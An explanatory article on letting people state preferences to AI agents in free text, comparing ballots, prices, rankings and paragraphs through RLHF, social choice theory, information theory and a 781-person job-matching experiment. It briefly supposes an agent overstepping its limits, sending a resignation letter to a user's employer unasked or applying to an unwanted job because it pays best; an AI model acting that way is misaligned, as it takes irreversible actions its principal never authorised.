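# Natural-Language Preference Elicitation: Letting People Tell an AI Agent What They Want and Why

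## What it means to state a preference in words

Natural-language preference elicitation means finding out what people want by letting them describe it in their own words, usually so that a computer system can act for them. It is an alternative to older methods in which people vote, name a price, rank a list or pick the better of two options. The subject draws on economics, voting theory and machine learning, and has grown since language models became able to turn a loosely worded paragraph into scores, rules or actions. Much of the interest concerns AI agents, which Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define in *The Coasean Singularity?* as autonomous systems that "perceive, reason, and act on behalf of human principals".

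Suppose a bookkeeper named Dana asks such an agent to handle a job search. Four employers are hiring: a school finance office, a hospital billing office, a warehouse stock office whose day ends at six, and an insurance call center. Dana could enter the same wishes in any of these forms:

| Form | What Dana enters |
|---|---|
| Ballot | A cross beside the school |
| Price | The lowest hourly wage she would accept: school $20, hospital $22, warehouse $26, call center $34 |
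| Ranking | School, hospital, warehouse, call center |
| Paragraph | "Apply to the school and the hospital this week. I like quiet work with numbers and can't stand the phone. I have to finish by four because I pick up my son. Never exaggerate my experience." |

The ballot gives Dana's top choice, and the ranking gives the full order. The prices also show how large the gaps between jobs are. The hospital would have to pay only $2 more than the school, while the call center would have to pay $8 more than the warehouse. If a library advertises a payroll job the next morning, none of these three covers it, but Dana's paragraph supports a fair guess that Dana would be interested, provided the day ends by four. However, a reader can't work out from the paragraph what wage would persuade Dana to put up with the phone.

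In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked 781 people on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, to write guidance for a friend who would pick tasks on their behalf. The participants then ranked 50 tasks (such as a 35-minute map exercise for $7.50 or a 20-minute survey about digital tools for $4) and chose a single task to apply for.

### Principals, options and scales

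An agent's principal is the person or group on whose behalf it acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic's Claude models should behave, distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests the model should weigh but for whom it does not act. Dana is a principal, and the hiring manager who reads her application is a third party.

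Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a principal wants. Ballots, posted prices, rankings and pairwise comparisons (choosing the better of two options) are fixed-option methods, in which someone else draws up the options and the principal can only respond to them. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses about the simplest version. It asks language models forced-choice questions that describe two states of the world and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply. Because framing can sway the answer, it varies the order of the options and records how often each is chosen.

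Recommendation systems have long relied on similar material, such as ratings, rankings and viewing records. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, point out that people form preferences over the features of items, not the items themselves. That is why Dana's paragraph can cover a job she has never seen.

Ordinal preferences rank the options, while cardinal preferences also specify how much better one option is than another. Rusak and colleagues illustrate both with a person who wants fruit that is crisp, tart and free of pits. This person ranks the apple first, then the banana, then the cherry. A cardinal version might put the apple at 1, the banana at 0.4 and the cherry at 0. Economists usually interpret such numbers through gambles. A value of 0.4 means the person would be indifferent between a banana for certain and a lottery with a 40 percent chance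 of an apple and a 60 percent chance of a cherry. The person's description also applies to new options such as a date, which ranks below the cherry because it has a pit and no tartness.

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their choices or ratings imply they want. The two can differ. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone taking Doritos whenever they are available. Habit and availability may explain this behavior, and the person might prefer to eat better. Stated preferences can also mislead, since people who ask for kale sometimes let it rot. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists revealed preferences as one of several things an AI system could align with, alongside instructions, intentions, ideal preferences, interests and values, and finds significant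 differences among them. In the pantry example, stocking Doritos might satisfy the person's revealed preference but none of the others.

### How comparisons train a model

Anyone who uses a language model has probably encountered a fixed-option method indirectly, because developers train models on comparisons that other people made. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides this technique, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers first train a model on example questions and answers until it can follow a request. Annotators then mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, for many such pairs, and developers use the marks to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the first model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers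 more likely.

The reason for using comparisons is practical. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to assign each a number, and they do it more reliably. To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

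P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability to about 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The penalty for a single comparison is about 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when the chosen answer is two points below.

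Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model partly by how well it predicts comparisons held back from training. A wide gap between scores doesn't show that people cared much either, because the formula places A far ahead even if nearly everybody prefers it only slightly. Annotators sometimes grade how strongly they prefer an answer, but according to Lambert, developers usually reduce the grade to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta kept the grade for Llama 2 as a margin in the formula, then removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

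RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert associates RLHF largely with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Its data come from annotators, whether developers train on their choices alone or also on their written comments. Dana was not one of those annotators, so an agent acting for her has to learn whatever is particular to her some other way.

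### Instructions, tastes, reasons and principles

Dana's paragraph mixes four kinds of content, which an agent could treat alike without trouble only until something changed. "Apply to the school and the hospital this week" is an instruction, which names an action. Her liking for quiet work with numbers is a taste, a standing preference that applies to many options. Picking up her son is a reason, since it explains why she wants something else. The ban on exaggeration is a general principle, meant to apply to everything the agent does for her.

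If the school withdraws its opening, the agent can no longer follow the instruction to apply there. The instruction doesn't authorize a substitute, so the agent should tell Dana and perhaps suggest the library. An instruction also stops applying once it has been carried out, so it would be absurd to apply to the hospital again next week. The taste, by contrast, applies to every new listing, and a listing can fit it more or less well. If the library job involves an hour of calls on Mondays, the agent should lower its rating slightly but keep it on the list.

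Suppose Dana's son joins an after-school club that runs until six. The four o'clock limit is no longer needed, and the warehouse becomes a serious option. An agent that had stored only "finish by four" would keep filtering it out, while one that had also stored the reason could notice the change. It should still ask before dropping the limit, because the club may meet only on Tuesdays. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) makes the general point that a request can name an action and also carry information about why the speaker wants it, which helps in deciding what to do in new contexts.

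A person's choice rarely shows why they made it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) therefore prompts a language model to imagine a large and varied group of people choosing between two items, and to give the different reasons they might have. The prompt excludes a fondness for parodies of Sparta because it is too specific to the pair, and "better acting" because it is a judgment of quality rather than a preference.

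People mix these kinds together in ordinary speech. In one dialogue from *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a user is on a diet but likes sweet things, and so prefers fruit to chips. The liking for sweetness would probably outlast the diet, but the preference for fruit over chips might not. The same user wants no caffeine after 2 pm and gives no reason. If the user started working nights, an agent could only guess that the rule was about sleep and that the cutoff should change.

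Principles should survive changes of this sort. If an application form asks for five years' experience and Dana has four, the agent should write four, however well the job suits her. Cases that nobody foresaw are harder. Askell and colleagues write that clear rules from a developer are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but that a model can do harm by following them rigidly where they no longer serve their goal. Anthropic mostly prefers to cultivate judgment and explain its rules, with a few hard constraints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes that company's equivalent document, separates hard rules that users cannot override from defaults, which are the model's best guess until a user or developer specifies otherwise. People seldom mark this difference when they instruct an agent, so "I have to finish by four" could be a hard rule or a default.

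### From words to action

To turn Dana's paragraph into a submitted application, the agent's designers need ways to collect the words, interpret them, combine them with other people's if others are involved, and act on the result.

Collecting preferences fails mostly because people leave things out. Askell and colleagues describe background standards that people might not mention even when asked about their goals. For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed assumes the fix will be in the same programming language. Follow-up questions help, but something has to determine when to stop asking. In the system that produced the diet dialogue, a language model picks each question, up to a maximum number, and also judges whether it has enough information, so an overconfident model would stop too early.

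The interpreting model is the language model that turns a person's words into scores, rankings, rules or actions. It can take them too literally or too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, and someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want new content. The diet dialogue contains a small error of this kind. When asked about drinks with a meal, the user answered "Cold, always", and the first rule the model wrote down was "Always serve drinks cold." This rule dropped the restriction to meals, so it would also apply to a morning coffee.

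Before language models, the main obstacle to using free text was interpreting it. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2011) described a method that could reason correctly from quite subtle preferences once they were in a formal notation. In one example, a traveler cares more about the length of the journey than the airline when there is a talk to give the next day, and more about the airline otherwise. To put such preferences into the notation, the user had to identify the relevant variables, work out which others affected each one, and then compare the importance of variables two at a time. The researchers granted that plain language would be more natural for the user, but left the translation from speech or text as an open practical question.

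Some programs also read preferences directly from text, but they had limited success with simple grammatical rules. *LLM-augmented Preference Learning from Natural Language* (2023) contrasts a plain statement preferring tea to coffee with a passage that ends "However, that was a while ago." Preferences were also hard to extract when they were spread over several sentences or only implied an alternative.

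When the principal is a group, such as a family planning a vacation, the agent has to combine its members' preferences. Even when their rankings are clear, the result depends on the counting rule. Suppose three people rank beach, lake, city and two rank lake, city, beach. The beach wins on first choices, three to two. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the lake wins seven to six. *Aggregation* treats the choice of rule as a value judgment. Free text also requires judging, before any counting, whether one person's "can't stand" outweighs another's "would rather not".

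An agent can understand what a user wants and still make a mistake in carrying it out. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that OpenAI classifies such mistakes as "execution errors", while misunderstanding what the user wanted counts as a misaligned goal. Attaching last year's résumé to Dana's application would be an execution error, which better elicitation could not fix. Applying to the call center because it pays best would be a misaligned goal, which better elicitation might have prevented. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimizing.

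An agent's actions can also have side effects that no instruction mentioned. OpenAI's guidance is that agents filling in missing details themselves should favor reversible steps, keep actions in proportion to the objective and avoid bad surprises. For example, Dana could withdraw a job application more easily than a resignation letter that the agent had sent to her current employer without being asked.

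## The theory: what ballots, prices and comparisons leave out

The theoretical case for letting people state preferences in words has four premises. First, agents face situations that the people they act for did not foresee, and to act well in them they need to know how much those people care, under what conditions and why. Second, ballots, prices and comparisons leave out most of this information. Third, language can express it. Fourth, people who are free to write anything will mostly write what is true. If all four hold, a written paragraph gives an agent more of what it needs than a ballot does.

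Few people dispute that agents need this kind of information. Dana's agent had a ranking of four jobs but couldn't use it to judge a fifth when one came up. The other premises are only partly true.

### Counting the bits

One way to compare the methods is by how much information an answer can carry. A bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely. An answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, and less if some values are more likely than others.

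| What a person submits | Possible answers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | at most 1 bit |
| Vote among five candidates | 5 | at most 2.3 bits |
| Bid in whole cents, up to $100 | 10,001 | at most 13.3 bits |
| Full ranking of 50 options | 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴ | at most 214 bits |
| 40 words of English | no fixed number | roughly 200 bits |

How much information a letter of English carries depends on how predictable the language is, because a letter the reader could have guessed adds little. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon measured this predictability by having people guess a passage one letter at a time. In one trial the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right. When the guesser knew the 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100. From such frequencies Shannon calculated that each further character, counting spaces,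 carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

The average English word has 4.5 letters, so 40 words with their spaces come to about 220 characters, or between 130 and 290 bits. The opening letters carry more bits each because the reader has less context; after 14 letters, the next one still carries 1.2 to 2.1 bits. So 200 bits is a reasonable round figure for a short message, though it may be low. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models to do the guessing and got results within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters. Their estimates kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, but a 40-word message is too short for that to matter.

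Language has no special advantage in how much information it can carry. Ranking 50 tasks, as Rusak and colleagues asked people to do, can convey about as much as 40 words, and so can 200 pairwise comparisons. Many of the bits in a message concern only its wording. Dana's choice between "can't stand the phone" and "hate taking calls" matters to Shannon's guesser but not to her agent. Rankings waste capacity too, since someone who puts one data-entry task near the top will probably put the next one there as well.

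What the bits are about matters more. All 214 bits of the ranking concern the 50 listed tasks. In principle, Dana and her agent could agree on a cipher in which each ordering of 50 items stood for a different message, and she could then send "finish by four" by reordering a list. But they both already know English, which has words for jobs that nobody listed, as well as for conditions, degrees of liking and causes. That is how a description of crisp, tart fruit could be used to rank a date.

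Language is also compact. If jobs differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the day ends by four, there are 1,024 kinds of job. A complete ranking of them would take nearly 8,800 bits, but the six words "I have to finish by four" rule out half of them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to long lists of comparisons, which they say take up enormous space and give little or no guidance in a new situation. They say utility functions, which score options by a formula, are compact too, so text isn't the only way to get this benefit.

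### Order without strength

Economists deliberately left out strength of preference. According to *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)*, an encyclopedia entry on the economist, the "new" welfare economics assumed that preferences were ordinal and that nobody could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, because there seemed to be no scientific basis for such comparisons. Kenneth Arrow worked within these assumptions in 1951, when he asked whether any rule could turn everyone's rankings into one consistent group ranking.

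Arrow set four conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. The rule must work whatever rankings people hold. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must too. The group's ordering of x and y must depend only on how individuals order those two, wherever they place a third option z. No single person's ranking may always prevail. Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, fails to produce a ranking when three people rank x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

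The condition about z is the one that keeps a rule from using strength of preference. In the vacation vote described earlier, the lake beat the beach seven to six on the Borda count. If the city is taken off the list, the beach wins three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about the beach or the lake. Arrow's condition forbids this. Yet the Borda count reflected a difference that might matter, because the lake voters had put the beach last and the beach voters had put the lake second. *Aggregation* gives a weaker condition that the Borda count does satisfy, under which a rule may consider how many options each voter ranks between two others. That number is a crude measure of strength, and it depends on which options someone chose to list.

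Sen thought Arrow's framework used too little information. Suppose two neighbors each want the city to mend their own roof first. Their rankings are opposite and don't show that one roof drips while the other has fallen in. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's 1998 award explains that refusing to compare people avoided a difficult question but also made it impossible to say anything worthwhile about inequality. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* called this a considerable drawback, because any serious social ethics presupposes some kind of equality between people. In his prize lecture, Sen (1999) counted assessing inequality and poverty among the tasks of social choice theory. Sen showed how the assumptions about comparing people affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists.

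Richer information does not remove every difficulty. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) found that even rules that compare both levels and differences of well-being must ignore a range of distributional questions. He also found that Arrow's unanimity condition is not the only obstacle to combining well-being with other kinds of information, which include many of the reasons people write down.

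Rankings also don't show whether a preference is about the person's own life or someone else's. *Aggregation* retells an example of Sen's in which two people, Prude and Lewd, consider a controversial book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides whether to read it themselves, Lewd reads it and Prude doesn't, but both would prefer the reverse. Respecting personal choice therefore conflicts with following a unanimous preference. A written statement could show that part of Prude's ranking is about Lewd's life, and a rule might then discount that part, but whether it should is a moral question that more text doesn't settle.

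### Two mild preferences against a strong one

Three friends are choosing between a seafood restaurant and an Italian one. Two slightly prefer seafood and would each pay $3 to get their way. The third is allergic to shellfish and would pay $60 to eat Italian. If they vote, seafood wins two to one. The ballots would be the same if the third friend merely felt like pasta, so you couldn't distinguish the two cases by counting the ballots differently.

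In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved a similar result about training language models, but for the preferences of a single party, the model's developer. In their example, model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favors B, but adding up the values favors A by 100 to 0.4.

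To prove this, suppose one model gives better medical answers and another writes better poems. Two developers agree on both judgments, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry, so they want different models. Yet their comparison data are identical, however much they collect. An algorithm that uses only those data has to pick the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

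Bradley-Terry scores don't solve this problem, because they reflect how often people choose an answer and not how much they care. Nearly everyone will reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so the formula treats the two errors as about equally important.

To remedy this, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would hypothetically pay to get one answer instead of another, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgments. Labelers reported that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. In one test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on prices selected the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on comparisons. In a more realistic test, the price-trained chatbot matched people's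 choices more often than the comparison-trained one when the researchers weighted each case by price (57 percent against 53), but less often on matters of style (56 percent against 67).

This is good evidence against relying on comparisons alone. It is weaker evidence for using text, because the missing information was a number, which Whitfill and Slocum collected with a fixed-option method.

Combining comparisons from many people loses information about preference strength in much the same way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person assigns every answer a private value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a multiplier β for how closely choices follow values. For example, if β is 10, and 60 percent of users prefer answer A by 0.2 while 40 percent prefer B by 0.8, A wins about 53 percent of comparisons,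 even though B's average value is 0.2 higher. A would also win about 53 percent if everyone preferred it by about 0.01.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average a method delivers, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, or 5 when β is 10. Nash learning from human feedback, which selects a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, reaches that limit. Standard RLHF can do far worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in β when training must also keep the model close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and typical distortion could be much smaller.

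Slightly better questions would recover some of the missing information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of voter types. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. An agent's designers could use either method without collecting any text.

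### The reasons behind a preference

Numbers can show how strong a preference is, but they convey the reasons for it poorly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it records only that one option is better than another. "Thick" concepts such as humor, beauty or health both describe and evaluate. On their account, people construct preferences from values like these by judging the options against several standards, weighing the judgments against each other where they can, and then deciding. An agent that learns only the decision has little basis for extending it to a new option in a way the person would endorse.

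People sometimes can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one with no political freedom. The person may think neither is better, but also not think they are equal. A forced comparison would still make them pick one. In a paragraph, they could instead say that they are torn and explain what draws them to each country. A good assistant would then help them make an informed choice without pretending to know the answer.

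Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score works well enough for choices like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They also argue that RLHF annotators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report their own preferences, and that the model should learn these standards. They would therefore align a general-purpose assistant with the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by the people it affects. The assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences to help them.

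*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out a more practical problem. Many preference datasets contain largely nonsensical conversations, in which annotators pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. Better datasets could fix that, but not the problem that Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in preference data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

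Well-chosen comparisons could reveal some reasons. If Dana were offered a job that ends at six and includes free after-school care, her answer would suggest a good deal about why she wants to finish by four. But the designer has to guess the reason before writing the question. Edelman and colleagues similarly argue that to find out whether people value integrity, a researcher has to ask about particular trade-offs, such as truth against kindness, and that only someone who already understands integrity would know which ones to ask about. With text, the principal can bring up a reason that the designer never thought of.

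Edelman and colleagues are nearly as critical of plain text. Suppose developers instruct a model to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The instruction doesn't determine whether the model should give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas, so the interpretation may vary from case to case. People asked about their values also tend to reply with political slogans, which can express a considered position or loyalty to a side. And if a paragraph comes from a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what the user wanted from what the system suggested and the user accepted. Edelman and colleagues would prefer structured models that record how values relate to one another and what justifies them, but concede that such models are still mostly theoretical.

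People may also be unable to say what they want. Halpern and colleagues observe that humans are far better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at specifying it formally, and that this was one reason for the move to comparisons. Dana's paragraph is much easier to write than a formal specification, but she could still leave out something she would have noticed at once in a bad job.

One proposal would extend the case for text to politics through free-form ballots. Citizens would write about their concerns instead of choosing a candidate whose platform roughly fits. Language models would then merge the ballots into a statement of the public's views, though how to represent each body of opinion proportionally remains an open question. Every ballot would have equal and limited influence, so people who wrote about everything would have less influence on the issue that mattered most to them.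 Critics reply that people understand their problems better than they understand the solutions. A patient can report truthfully that the nearest clinic is two hours away and still be wrong about how to pay for a closer one. A model could try to separate complaints from remedies and give more weight to the complaints, but it would then have considerable power over how each ballot was interpreted.

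### What a price adds

The economist Friedrich Hayek saw an advantage in messages that carry very little information. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, began by granting that the economic problem would be simple if somebody had all the relevant information and a given system of preferences. But this knowledge is scattered, and only individuals know the relative importance of their own ends, as Hayek puts it in a passage that Watkins reproduces in *Friedrich von Hayek and the Price System*. Hayek's solution was the price system. When a valuable new use for tin raises its price, people economize on tin without knowing why, an example that Dourado discusses in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*.

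It is a strength of prices that they carry so little information. A canning company can act on a price immediately, whereas reading every tin user's reasons would leave it little time for canning. An agent faces the same problem if it has to take thousands of people's paragraphs into account, although language models have made the reading much easier than it was in 1945.

Prices also discourage exaggeration, because someone who bids $60 for something worth $3 to them may have to pay the $60. Writing "I desperately want this" carries no such risk. Whitfill and Slocum gave up this safeguard when they asked for hypothetical payments. But real payments are biased by wealth, since $60 is trivial to one person and a week's groceries to another. A bid therefore reflects both how much someone wants something and how much money they have, so comparing people is still difficult.

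Prices and text can also serve different purposes in the same transaction. Dana could write her agent a paragraph about what she wants, and the agent could negotiate a wage with an employer who never sees it. Prices may also help with congestion when agents make applications almost effortless to send. Hayek's argument is mainly about information passing between strangers, and it doesn't settle how an agent should learn what its own principal wants.

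### Cheap talk and exaggeration

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Such messages can still be informative when the sender and receiver want the same thing. Dana gains nothing by lying to her own agent about when she picks up her son, so the agent has good reason to believe her.

Suppose ten parents want two early shifts, and a manager gives the shifts to whoever seems to need them most. Each parent has a reason to sound desperate, and once they all do, the manager can't tell from their words who needs the shifts most. In the standard economic model, when the speaker's and listener's interests only partly overlap, vague messages can remain credible but precise ones cannot. The manager might be able to trust "I'd rather have mornings" but not "mornings are worth nine out of ten to me."

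Fixed-option methods can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, where at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking. Under any such rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favorite always wins.

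In the vacation vote, a voter can gain by misreporting. If one of the three beach voters falsely ranks the lake last, the lake drops from seven points to six and ties with the beach. The beach then wins if the group breaks ties alphabetically. Pairwise comparisons are open to similar tactics, and *Aggregation* warns that annotators may label strategically if they expect to benefit from the result.

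The theorem still applies when people write paragraphs instead of ranking options, because Allan Gibbard's version allows messages of any kind, including essays. Unless one person dictates the outcome, no procedure based on such messages can guarantee that everyone has a message that is best for them whatever the others write.

Under a random dictatorship, a lottery picks one person and that person's favorite wins, so nobody has a reason to lie about their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example of a manipulation-proof rule for aligning models. But an option that everyone ranks second can never win, even if it would be a good compromise.

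Other rules work only for certain kinds of question. Suppose three people share an office and want it at 66, 68 and 76 degrees, and each is happier the closer it gets to their ideal. If they set the thermostat to the average, 70, the one who wants 76 can get it by claiming to want 94. If they use the median, 68, the same lie doesn't change the temperature. But the median resists exaggeration by leaving out how strongly anyone feels, so the person who wants 76 gets no extra weight even if they have poor circulation.

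A rule can take account of how strongly people feel and still discourage exaggeration if it makes them pay. *Aggregation* covers the best-known version, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each person for the losses their participation causes everyone else. In the restaurant example, the allergic friend gets the Italian restaurant and pays $6, because the other two lose $3 each. A friend who just felt like pasta and valued it at $4 could also win by claiming $60, but would then pay $6 for something worth $4. But payments bring back the bias toward people with money, and many groups would not want to use them for such questions.

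Reasons help most when somebody can check them. "I'm allergic to shellfish" is a factual claim that a doctor's note could support, and someone who made it up would have to keep pretending at every later dinner. Nobody can check a rating like "I'd give Italian ten out of ten." Reasons can also help people find an option nobody had listed, such as a third restaurant with good fish and no shellfish.

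Asking people for reasons solves little if nobody can check them. People will learn which reasons the interpreting model gives more weight to and will supply those, whether or not they are true. People who write persuasively, or who have an AI model do it for them, will gain influence over people who don't. An ordinary ballot avoids this because each vote counts the same, however well the voter could have argued for it.

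## Experiments that compare written descriptions with rankings and examples

A language model can handle a tidy description fairly easily. When Rusak and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sentence about crisp, tart fruit without pits, it ranked the apple, banana, cherry and date correctly. Real people's descriptions are messier and may leave out what matters most. A few experiments have therefore collected both free text and structured answers, mostly from paid online participants, and compared how well each predicts people's later choices.

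### Ranking fifty tasks

Rusak and colleagues recruited 781 people to describe the online tasks they liked and disliked, and then to rank 50 tasks. Participants could earn a bonus if their description fitted their ranking. The tasks paid $10 to $20 an hour, took 5 to 45 minutes, and appeared in a random order that participants could rearrange as much or as little as they wished.

Software recorded every move. Most people worked from the top down, moving a favorite into first place, then another into second, and stopped long before the bottom. Some also moved a few tasks they disliked to the end. People seldom moved anything into the ranks between 20 and 45.

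The researchers measured how much sorting people had done by calculating the fewest moves that would turn each shuffled list into the submitted one. Fully sorting 50 shuffled items takes 39 moves on average, and none of 1,000 simulated shuffles took fewer than 34. The participants' lists took about 19, and roughly 90 percent of them took fewer than 34. The average submission therefore left about 31 of the 50 tasks in their shuffled order relative to one another.

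So in practice, a ranking of 50 options carries far less than the 214 bits it could. Someone who places ten favorites and leaves the other 40 alone supplies at most 55 bits. The submitted list doesn't show where the sorting stopped, so an agent that treated the whole list as deliberate would mistake the random order of the remaining options for a preference.

Low stakes might explain some of the lack of effort, but probably not all of it. One of the researchers taught an MBA course in which student teams used the same interface to rank 31 company projects. The ranking determined which project each team would work on for a semester, and the teams had days to think about it. They sorted their lists more thoroughly than the online participants, but many teams still left their lists partly unsorted.

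The written descriptions included details that a ranking would hardly reveal. One participant worked mostly on a phone and refused to download apps or use a camera. Another had no microphone set up and valued privacy. A third avoided anything about animals because an earlier task had shown upsetting material without a warning.

To turn the descriptions into cardinal utilities, Rusak and colleagues had a language model evaluate each task with the same kind of lottery used for the banana, with the participant's favorite task in place of the apple and the least favorite in place of the cherry. The model picked the least favorite task from the description, but the researchers took the favorite from the participant's own ranking, so the utilities didn't come from text alone.

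The researchers then compared the order implied by the utilities with each participant's ranking, leaving out the favorite. The remaining 49 tasks form 1,176 pairs, and a random order would disagree with the participant on about 588 of them. The model's order usually disagreed on far fewer, though it left plenty of room for improvement. It disagreed less with people who had made more moves (correlation −0.38). Rusak and colleagues conclude that the half-sorted rankings probably make the model look worse than it is. That is plausible, but people who rank carefully may also write better descriptions, which would produce the same correlation.

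### Three ways to assign the tasks

Because the rankings were unreliable, the researchers also tested how useful the descriptions were. They placed each participant in two simulated job markets of 50 people, where each person could get only one task. In the congested market, the other 49 were the people whose rankings were most similar to the participant's, so many of them wanted the same tasks. The uncongested market used the 49 people whose rankings differed most.

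Three procedures then assigned the tasks. Under random serial dictatorship, a lottery puts people in order, and each in turn gets the task they ranked highest among those still available. In the single-application game, everyone applies for one task. If several people apply for the same task, one of them is chosen at random and the others get nothing. The Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism (1979) requires cardinal utilities, so it used the ones the model had derived from the descriptions. It gives everyone the same budget of play money to spend on chances of getting tasks. The prices of popular tasks rise until the chances sold for each task add up to 100 percent, and a lottery then assigns the tasks.

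A small example shows why strength of preference matters when people compete. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all rank three tasks in the same order, with these utilities:

| | Map exercise | Puzzle | Long survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cal | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Under random serial dictatorship, each person has a one-in-three chance of each task. Ana's expected utility is 0.63, and Ben's and Cal's are 0.37. With play money, the price of the map exercise rises until a full budget buys only half a chance of it. Ana does better to spend her budget on the puzzle, which she gets for certain, and Ben and Cal each get half a chance of the map exercise. Expected utility rises to 0.9 for Ana and 0.5 each for Ben and Cal. The three rankings are identical, so nobody could have told from them that Ana should be the one to give up the map exercise. If the three had different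 favorites, everyone could have their first choice and nobody would need the utilities.

In simulations of uncongested markets, random serial dictatorship gave most people their first choice, and the Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism did slightly worse. In congested markets, Hylland-Zeckhauser gave more people tasks near the top of their preferences, whether the researchers measured those preferences by the participants' own rankings or by the model's utilities. The utilities are a questionable measure here because the mechanism used the same numbers to assign the tasks.

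Two days after the ranking exercise, 704 of the participants returned. Each saw the tasks that the three procedures had assigned to them in one of their two markets, without knowing which procedure had produced which, and picked the one they liked best. In the uncongested condition, about 45 percent picked the task from the single-application game, which was usually one they had singled out themselves. About 35 percent picked the one from random serial dictatorship, and fewer picked the one from Hylland-Zeckhauser. In the congested condition, the game's share fell to around 30 percent and Hylland-Zeckhauser's rose substantially, but participants picked the task from random serial dictatorship most often.

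Congestion made the matches from written descriptions more competitive, but the most popular matches still came from people's own half-sorted rankings. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's abstract, which reports that participants preferred the model's matches to simpler alternatives under high congestion.

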